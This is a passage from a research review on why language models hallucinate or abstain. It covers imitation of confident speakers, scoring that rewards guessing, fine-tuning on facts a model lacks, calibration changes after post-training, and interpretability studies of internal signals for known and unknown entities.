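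*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports some evidence of the effect in current chat models. When models saw an earlier assistant turn that confidently stated an answer, followed by neutral evidence, abstention was 31.9 percentage points lower in Gemma and 6.7 points lower in gpt-oss than without that turn. When an insistent user made the claim instead, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and barely changed in Gemma. The user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the difference may come from the wording rather than the speaker. Post-training that taught a model to stand by its earlier answers could also produce the same behavior.

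### A future president and an invented acrobat

The base version of Meta's Llama 3 can guess where the chat version abstains. When a user asked who was president of Russia in 2080, the base model named Sergei Ivanov, and the chat model answered that it didn't know. The base model also made up details about a trapeze artist who never existed, while the chat model answered that it knew of no such performer.

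The base model had enough information to treat 2080 as the future. It guessed that its training had ended in June 2022, which was not far off. When the prompt presented the text as the output of a system that doesn't hallucinate, the base model often said "I don't know" about 2080 while still naming the president in 2018. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the speaker that the prompt implied. This framing did not work every time, and a handful of prompts is too few to establish how common the effect is.

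The question about the obscure trapeze artist is harder. Nobody can know who will be president in 2080, so the network can correctly abstain on that question by imitating any careful speaker. But a circus historian might well know about the trapeze artist. The network will abstain at the right times only if its answers depend on what it encodes itself, and a prompt about a careful speaker doesn't guarantee that they will.

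### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors follow from the statistics of rare facts, and that models then keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Their explanation of confident errors does not refer to a speaker.

Their proof relates writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. Take a test set made up half of valid responses and half of random errors, and use the network to sort it: a response counts as valid if the network gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then, for a base model trained on error-free text,

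error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the network gives to responses above the threshold with the share of such responses in the training text. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is less than 0.01. Training to predict text also pushes δ towards zero. A network that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

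Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are like this. The share of observations seen exactly once estimates well the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

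These limits apply to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors. They blame grading for the persistence of hallucinations. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On the library question, guessing "1908" earns half a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

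*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how scoring models by accuracy can favour a less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to keep the one that guesses.

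### Telling the two explanations apart

For base models, the two explanations overlap. In the part of their proof that deals with arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues let the training text determine how often each question is answered and how often the response is "I don't know". A network that fits this text perfectly will say "I don't know" as often as the text does, just as the network in the library example hedges 2 per cent of the time. The statistical argument also predicts how many errors the network will make and which facts they will concern, while the imitation argument explains why those errors sound so confident.

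The disagreement is mainly about post-training. Reinforcement learning should correct copied overconfidence only if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention, so that a model that misjudges its own knowledge earns less reward. If both score zero, reinforcement learning favours guessing, so Kalai and colleagues can explain why the habit survives despite developers' years of work to make models more reliable.

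However, grading for accuracy can't explain why a model withholds a right answer it encodes, because the model gains a point by giving that answer, whoever is supposed to be speaking. It also doesn't explain why Llama 3's base model abstained when the prompt described a more careful system.

The rare-facts argument doesn't easily explain invented references. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, in catalogues, CVs and other publications, yet models have often made up references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store such details. Imitation could explain the exact wording, since scholars usually have the source in front of them and don't hedge its title, but it doesn't explain why the network failed to learn the title.

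The explanations also predict different answers to the library question. Pure imitation gives 1908, 1911 and 1913 in proportion to their probabilities and hedges 2 per cent of the time. Training for accuracy alone should produce "1908" every time, which would raise accuracy from 38 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which looks more like imitation but doesn't rule out training for accuracy, because a model with no information about the birthday would score equally well with any date.

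A more direct test is to change only the speaker. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that models told to answer as experts used more cautious language and gave longer answers, without a proportionate gain in information. This fits the argument that a model's hedging depends on the speaker it imitates, but it also shows that an expert persona doesn't always make a model sound more certain.

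Announcing a penalty for wrong answers is a limited test of why a model guesses. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models did abstain more as the penalty rose, though at the harshest penalties they would still have scored better by never answering. Guessing that persists despite instructions could have come from copied answers or from earlier rewards.

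*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 per cent, but it raised expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 per cent. Using the usual chat format added another 2.7 per cent to the error. Post-training often combines example answers with rewards, so this comparison also can't show which of them raised the error.

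Separating the effects of imitation and grading would take two experiments, each starting from copies of the same base model. In the first, developers would train the copies on identical example answers, then reward them under different rules, only one of which penalized wrong answers more than abstentions. If the copies then hedged at very different rates, grading would be a strong influence. In the second, developers would use no rewards and would train some copies on answers from people who knew more than the network and others on answers from people who knew less. If the copies' hedging matched what those people knew rather than what the network encoded, imitation would be enough to produce both the confident guesses and the withheld knowledge.

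## What fine-tuning on other people's answers teaches

Several studies come close to the second of these experiments. They test which facts a network already encodes, then vary how many of the example answers contain facts it lacks. Most follow up on an argument that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in a 2023 talk.

### Schulman's argument

Schulman pictured a network's knowledge as a graph of facts collected during the first stage of training, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Fine-tuning then teaches the network how to turn that graph into answers. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", and the graph contains this fact, the network learns to answer from the graph. Another example might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", wasn't in the earlier training data, the example trains the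 network to name a film without having the title in its graph, even though the answer is correct.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explains that training a network on an example whose answer it doesn't know can have two effects. The network may memorise that one answer, which does little harm but is not much use. Or it may learn the more general behaviour of producing an answer whether or not it has one. The opposite mistake can occur if the example answers come from another model that declined some questions. The network may then learn to abstain on facts that it encodes but the other model lacked.

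Whether an example is good training therefore depends on what the network already encodes. If an annotator answers the library question with "1908", the example helps a network that encodes the date but teaches one that doesn't to guess. The annotator can look up the date but can't tell from it whether the network encodes it. This is another case of the hidden-information problem, in which the annotator is the better-informed speaker. Schulman expected the same problem in small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT's network encodes more than theirs do.

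He proposed using example answers to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to express it. Goldberg went further, writing that the case for reinforcement learning "provably holds" for questions of fact. That claim is too strong, because the argument depends on what a network generalises from its examples, which only experiments can establish. At the time, one reader of Goldberg's essay objected that in OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the version trained only on example answers hallucinated less than both the base model and the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Another asked why the argument should hold, since fine-tuning changes all the weights and might simply add the missing fact to the graph.

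### Learning facts the network lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short questions about people, places and works, such as where a town is or who founded a company. Before any fine-tuning, the model answered each question under ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded one answer built from the most probable tokens and 16 answers sampled at random, 170 answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

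- highly known, if the most probable answer was right under every prompt (24 per cent of facts);
- maybe known, if it was right under some prompts (23 per cent);
- weakly known, if it was never right but at least one sampled answer was (17 per cent);
- unknown, if all 170 answers were wrong (36 per cent).

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer from what it had encoded before fine-tuning.

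The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce every example, and its test accuracy had fallen. With a half-unknown training set, accuracy dropped from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. A simple equation fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

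accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. Accuracy fell even on highly known facts. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. So fine-tuning did add the missing facts, as Goldberg's reader had suggested, but it made the model worse at recalling others.

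In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Out of 100 test questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the real answers. Abstaining removed most of the errors, but also about seven right answers. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, and others were probably facts that the model encoded but no longer gave.

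### What sets the form of a guess

A network that can't reproduce the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its training error by learning what such answers usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it learns one "blind guess" for all of them:

P_unf = the distribution P over answers that minimises Σ loss(P, target answer), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

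P doesn't depend on the question, so the guess is the same whatever the user asks. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model's answers would drift towards this distribution as test questions became less familiar.

They checked this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In the first training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

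A second experiment used trivia questions and bears more directly on Schulman's argument. Kang and colleagues trained three models:

- one on the true answer to every question;
- one on true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones;
- one on the same number of "I don't know" answers, attached to questions at random.

As the test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second abstained more often. The third model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The second and third models were trained on equally many admissions of ignorance, but only the second model's examples matched the gaps in its own knowledge. A model therefore needs examples that match its own knowledge to learn when to say "I don't know".

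Reinforcement learning did better only when the reward favored abstaining over guessing. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. Both policies suit the reward, because a random choice among four letters earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. Kang and colleagues studied each task separately and leave open what happens when a model partly knows an answer, as it often does in real use.

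### Overfitting, forgetting or a habit of guessing

Overfitting, which means memorising the training examples too closely, could also explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. The harm appeared late in training, when the model was memorising its examples. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. If developers can avoid the harm by stopping earlier, it may be weak evidence of a habit of guessing.

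Gekhman and colleagues still favoured the habit as the explanation, because training on unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that never appeared in training, such as who founded a company. The estimated drop was smaller on those questions, 3.0 points instead of 8.3, but it followed the same pattern.

Newer experiments suggest a different cause for the lost facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) first repeats the older result with three newer models. After a small Qwen 2.5 model was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. The larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models lost 11 to 12 points. Training only on known facts caused no such loss.

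Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers reasoned that both kinds should do similar harm if the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knew. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered the score on real places by 39 points, while the random labels never lowered it by more than 4. Names that mixed real and random pieces had an effect in between. The network stored equally many facts in both cases, which also counts against the idea that it had run out of room.

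Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which the network stores each fact under an internal representation of its subject. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece changes its answer about Milan roughly as follows:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ≈ (size of the update towards "Greece") × (overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan)

The overlap is large for a realistic name like Bergadena and small for a random label. These changes accumulate as the model learns many new facts, until "Greece" outscores "Italy" for some real Italian cities. The internal activity for real places also shifted about twice as far when the model learned realistic names as when it learned random labels.

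This is good evidence that interference, more than a habit of guessing, destroys known facts, but it is weaker evidence that the models did not learn to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tested the models only on questions the models had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so a model that had learned to invent answers to unfamiliar questions could still have scored perfectly. A model might also have learned to guess only when it encountered a strange label, which would not affect its answers about Milan.

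Early stopping doesn't remove the habit either. At its best stopping point, the model that Gekhman and colleagues trained on real answers still answered every test question and got 57 per cent of them wrong. Kang and colleagues' trivia models handled unfamiliar questions differently because their unfamiliar training examples had different answers attached, and interference between similar names doesn't explain that difference. Fine-tuning on unknown facts therefore seems both to overwrite some known facts and, separately, to set what the model does when it has no answer.

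### Examples matched to the network

If the right answer depends on the network, developers can test the network before they write the examples. Meta did this for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. The developers took a passage from the text used in the first stage of training and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They then sampled several answers from Llama 3, rather than relying on a human annotator's knowledge, and had the model judge them. The resulting examples encouraged the model to answer when it had the knowledge and refuse when it was unsure. This may be why the chat version of Llama 3 abstained when asked about the trapeze artist.

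The procedure needs the developers' training text and a reliable judge. Meta also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where the training text often contained contradictions or errors. R-Tuning, a related method, also bases its refusals on tests of what a model knows.

Fine-tuning a model only on facts it knows well can make its fainter knowledge harder to reach, even if none of the example answers is an abstention. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on maybe-known facts gave better overall accuracy than training on highly known ones, 43.6 against 40.5 per cent. The gain came mostly from other maybe-known facts, where accuracy rose from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues found a stronger effect in a small model, whose accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 15 per cent to about 5 after training only on highly known facts.

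A model can also learn new facts while forgetting fewer of those it already knows. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of a frozen earlier copy. This reduced the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. They also tried the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, and the penalty reduced this drop to 1.7. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes another approach, which is to teach the relevant facts through further text prediction before fine-tuning starts.

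Matching the training answers to the model matters for skills too. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the published solutions to a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent. When they used the model's own correct solutions instead, its accuracy rose to 94.6 per cent.

There is less evidence for the other half of Schulman's argument, that training can teach a model to withhold what it knows. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B questions with supporting documents, then sampled more answers to the questions where it had replied "I don't know". Among the attempts that gave an answer, accuracy was low on most of these questions, but above half on some and nearly perfect on a few. The model was therefore abstaining on some questions it could usually answer, though the experiment doesn't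 show which part of its training caused this.

### How each kind of post-training changes calibration

Schulman's claim that training on example answers causes overconfidence and reinforcement learning corrects it has not held up well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts nearly the reverse. Its theory gives reason to expect calibrated probabilities after any training that consists of predicting text, including supervised fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning or training on people's preferences.

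Xie and colleagues compared training methods on the chat version of Qwen3-4B, using the same training data for each. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its answer, or to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error from 16.3 points to 3.4, while reinforcement learning and preference training made confidence less reliable. They explain that the text prediction used in supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to whichever answer scores slightly better, until the model is almost certain of it.

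The result is less damaging to Schulman's argument than it looks. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, and for the maths and trivia tasks Xie and colleagues used answers that the model itself had produced. They therefore tested supervised fine-tuning on examples matched to the model, whereas Schulman was worried about examples that are not. The model had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the result shows that fine-tuning can repair calibration after that stage.

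Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that the best training method depends on when one measures confidence. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems in three ways. One copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions, and another from rewards for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies a target for each token. Ortega and colleagues proposed using an expert in a similar way.

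The first column of figures below shows how well the model's confidence before the first token separated problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The second shows accuracy when the model attempted each problem many times and its most common answer counted as its final answer. The third shows the same using only the most confident tenth of attempts.

| Further training | Confidence before answering | Vote of all attempts | Vote of the most confident tenth |
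|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Larger model's solutions | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence was misleading, but its confidence over a finished solution was useful. After the model was trained to copy the larger model's solutions, its initial confidence predicted success at close to chance, as one would expect if it had taken on the manner of a stronger solver, though it also gave the best signal for abandoning a bad attempt partway through. On-policy distillation produced the best initial signal, but later in a solution the model could be more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones. These figures measure how well confidence ranks answers, and a model can rank them well while being far too confident about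 all of them.

Comparisons of whole chat models with their base versions still show overconfidence in the chat models. *DiCal* (2026) reports it for several post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version is well calibrated on MMLU. The size of the effect varies widely. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, post-training raised the calibration error of Llama 3.1 70B from 5.7 to 8.0 points, and that of Gemma 3 4B from 6.2 to 38.4.

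The same paper also found that chat models rated an answer as 16 to 27 points more likely to be right, on average, when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. This could be because the models credit the Assistant with more knowledge than the user, or because training taught them to stand by earlier answers.

The 2024 findings on unknown facts therefore still hold in newer models, and there is now a better explanation of why known facts disappear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most of the tests use short questions without documents. The fine-tuning experiments from 2026 also used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The calibration results don't contradict these findings, because a network with calibrated probabilities can still word its answers too confidently, as in the library example.

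## Signals inside the network that mark what it knows

A model can decline to answer questions about the obscure trapeze artist and still answer them about a famous one only if its internal activity differs between the two names and that difference affects its reply. Researchers have found such a difference in many models, but how much it affects the reply varies by model and question.

### The default reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku

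Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable copy of the network by replacing some of its parts with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they could then graph how these features strengthened or weakened one another as the copy computed the next token. Because the graph describes the copy, they checked it by changing the same features in the original model.

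Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model has no facts about. When the prompt was plain text and read "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude continued with pickleball. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Claude apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him. The graph for the start of that apology shows how it came about:

1. The question activated features that favour naming a sport.
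2. Features that respond to almost any chat between a human and the Assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features.
3. The parts of the name activated "unknown name" features, which strengthened the "can't answer" features.
4. The "can't answer" features outweighed the sport features, and the reply began with an apology.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the name activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball". Not answering is therefore the default in this circuit, and Claude answers when it recognises something that overrides it.

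Changing the features in Claude mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named sports apparently at random, including chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The default seems to belong to the Assistant. Lindsey and colleagues explain that guessing a sport is reasonable when continuing plain text, and that fine-tuning teaches the model to avoid guessing "when acting in the Assistant character". In terms of imputed knowledge, the Assistant is a speaker who doesn't know until a familiar name appears. But the comparison was between a chat and plain text, so the default could come from the chat format rather than the character. A model playing a pirate in the same chat might keep the default, since Danilov and colleagues found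 that role-play personas retain many of the Assistant's features.

A familiar name can switch off Claude's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact. The model may then give a plausible but wrong answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt, while Batson's had activated none of the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question too.

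*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on what a model recalls about a familiar subject from wrong answers that don't. Training may not easily correct the first kind. Models trained on 1,000 examples of declining questions that lead to the second kind declined only about 28 per cent of questions that lead to the first. Training directly on questions that lead to the first kind raised the figure to just 33 per cent, apparently because the internal activity varies too much between familiar subjects for the model to learn a common pattern.

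The circuit is only part of the explanation. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and interventions had interesting effects only when they were strong compared with the features' usual activity. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

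### Features for known and unknown names

Similar features exist in open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had the base models Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active on the last token of each name, and scored each feature:

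separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. The best features of both kinds worked for all four types of subject and lay in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. The titles "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" differed in the same way.

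Chat training appears to have put these features to use. Ferrando and colleagues took the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and added a multiple of a feature's direction, d, to the internal activity, x:

new activity = x + αd

Researchers call this steering. When steered with the unknown-name direction, the model abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it normally gives. The known-name direction lowered abstention only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. The model normally abstained when asked for the birth date of a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but when steered it described a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. When the researchers removed the unknown-name direction from the weights, the model abstained much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama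 3.1 8B. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, so the directions must have existed before chat training taught the model to abstain.

Steering also affected how the network looks up facts. Certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, normally fetch facts from the last token of a name. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones, but steering with the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names. A mistaken "unknown" signal might therefore make a fact harder to retrieve as well as trigger an apology.

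Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2B, an older chat model, whose activity just before the answer partly predicted errors. When one of two answers was wrong and the other right, this activity would identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. The feature also responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" in ordinary text. The researchers had excluded every question on which the model abstained, so in these cases the model answered despite the warning signal.

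### Whether the network uses these features

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but strong steering might work in a way that the network never uses by itself. Ferrando and colleagues had added a direction about twice as large as the activity it was changing. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment and then tried smaller changes. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names, and that strong steering raises the abstention rate of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from 33 to 79 per cent on 400 questions. But when they set the unknown-name feature on a single token to a high value that still occurs naturally, abstention rose by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they set it on the same token to the value that strong steering reaches, abstention rose by 12 points.

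Che and Li also copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. If A is the abstention rate, then

share explained = (A for known subjects with the "unknown" value copied in − A for known subjects) / (A for unknown subjects − A for known subjects)

A share of 1 would mean that copying this one value reproduces the whole difference in abstention. The share was 0.12 for the unknown-name feature and 0.05 for the known-name feature, neither clearly different from zero. The method can detect such an effect, because when Che and Li set a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value, those refusals rose by 29 points.

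Gemma still abstained 28 points more often on unknown subjects than on known ones, so information about familiarity must still reach the reply. Che and Li tried a broader direction, computed from the average difference between known and unknown names. Giving known subjects the "unknown" value along this direction accounted for 27 per cent of the gap in Gemma and 89 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Giving unknown subjects the "known" value closed 61 per cent of the gap in Gemma but only 7 per cent in Llama, where other parts of the network may carry the same information. These results suggest that the signal is spread over many components.

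Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found that reading the signal is easier than using it to change behaviour. A probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real subjects from questions about invented ones, but steering the model along the average difference between its activations for the two kinds of question led it to make things up more often. The perfect score is less impressive because some of the invented names, such as Norlandia, are obviously made up. However, one attention head also separated obscure real subjects from well-known ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by how the names look.

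### Models that carry the signal and never abstain

Some models have an internal signal of what they know but don't usually act on it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve chat models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. A probe read the network's activity at the end of the question, before the answer began. In the largest model of each family, the probe scored a real name above an invented one 86 to 93 per cent of the time. A classifier based only on the name's spelling did so at most 79 per cent of the time.

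Three of those four models never abstained in 1,600 answers each. One of them, Qwen3-14B, was right in only 16 per cent of its answers about even the most popular subjects. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, abstained in 44 per cent of its answers about real subjects and 62 per cent of those about invented ones. But among real subjects, it abstained in more than half of its answers about people and only 3 per cent of those about cities, which suggests that much of its abstention is caution about biographies.

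Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing towards "familiar" reduced abstention about obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model made up biographies for them. Brzezinka applied the push throughout the answer and notes that this doesn't show whether the model normally uses the direction when it abstains.

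Unlike Claude, which declines by default, Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 questions, and it abstained on 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Recent dates seem to have triggered the abstentions, rather than gaps in what the network had learned.

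Kazei also found that most of these abstentions did not conceal a correct answer. Pushing the model's internal activity away from abstaining turned most of them into wrong answers. Pushing it towards abstaining on questions the model had got wrong made nearly every reply begin with "As", the usual start of "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30 per cent of the replies abstained. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect.

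Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5 per cent of the recent questions it didn't answer correctly. Its internal activity was also a better guide than Qwen3-1.7B's to whether an answer would be right. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, a probe of this activity improved on predictions from the question's wording by 25 points in Llama and 4 points in Qwen. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to abstain on questions that tests had shown it couldn't answer. That training may have strengthened the signal as well as teaching the model to act on it, but the two models differ in many other ways.

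Apart from Claude, the models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the questions ask for one fact about one named subject. In a long answer, a familiar name at the start is weak evidence that the model knows each of the facts that follow.

### Errors made despite knowing the answer

Models also make mistakes on questions that they can normally answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens in the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They reused their six-attempt test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the models knew about two-thirds of the answers and lacked about 30 per cent. On Natural Questions, which come from web searches, the models knew about a third and lacked 60 to 64 per cent. Fewer than 6 per cent of the questions fell in between.

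Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again with four kinds of prompt. Truthful prompts included an instruction to answer accurately, and realistic prompts resembled ordinary requests. Persona prompts were written in different voices, such as a nervous, hesitant user's. The Alice-Bob prompt, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, cast the model as Bob, the weaker of two students, who needs only half marks to pass. The table shows the percentage of known questions that the models now got wrong.

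| | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: Gemma | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| TriviaQA: Llama | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| TriviaQA: Mistral | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions: Gemma | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Natural Questions: Llama | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Natural Questions: Mistral | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

With realistic prompts, Llama got about 3 in every 100 TriviaQA questions wrong despite knowing the answer. Missing knowledge caused far more errors, since Llama lacked the answer to 31 in 100.

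Most of the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer don't seem to depend on a character either. Even when the prompt insisted on accuracy, Llama changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Casting the model as Bob raised the error rate by at most about three points over realistic prompts, and the spelling mistakes and low pass mark may explain some of that increase. The example persona prompt describes the person asking rather than the one answering, so it isn't a clean test of the speaker's knowledge. A probe trained to detect these errors under one kind of prompt worked nearly as well under the others, which suggests the persona and Alice-Bob prompts don't produce a different kind of error.

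*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares these slips to one people make on a well-known trick question, which asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. The question's wording makes that answer seem right, and the surrounding text may have the same effect in a language model.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of error differ by steering the models away from their typical activity during errors and towards that during right answers. Steering can't supply a fact that the network lacks, so it should mainly help with errors made despite knowledge. On TriviaQA it corrected 13 to 21 per cent of those errors and 5 to 7 per cent of the errors caused by missing knowledge. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

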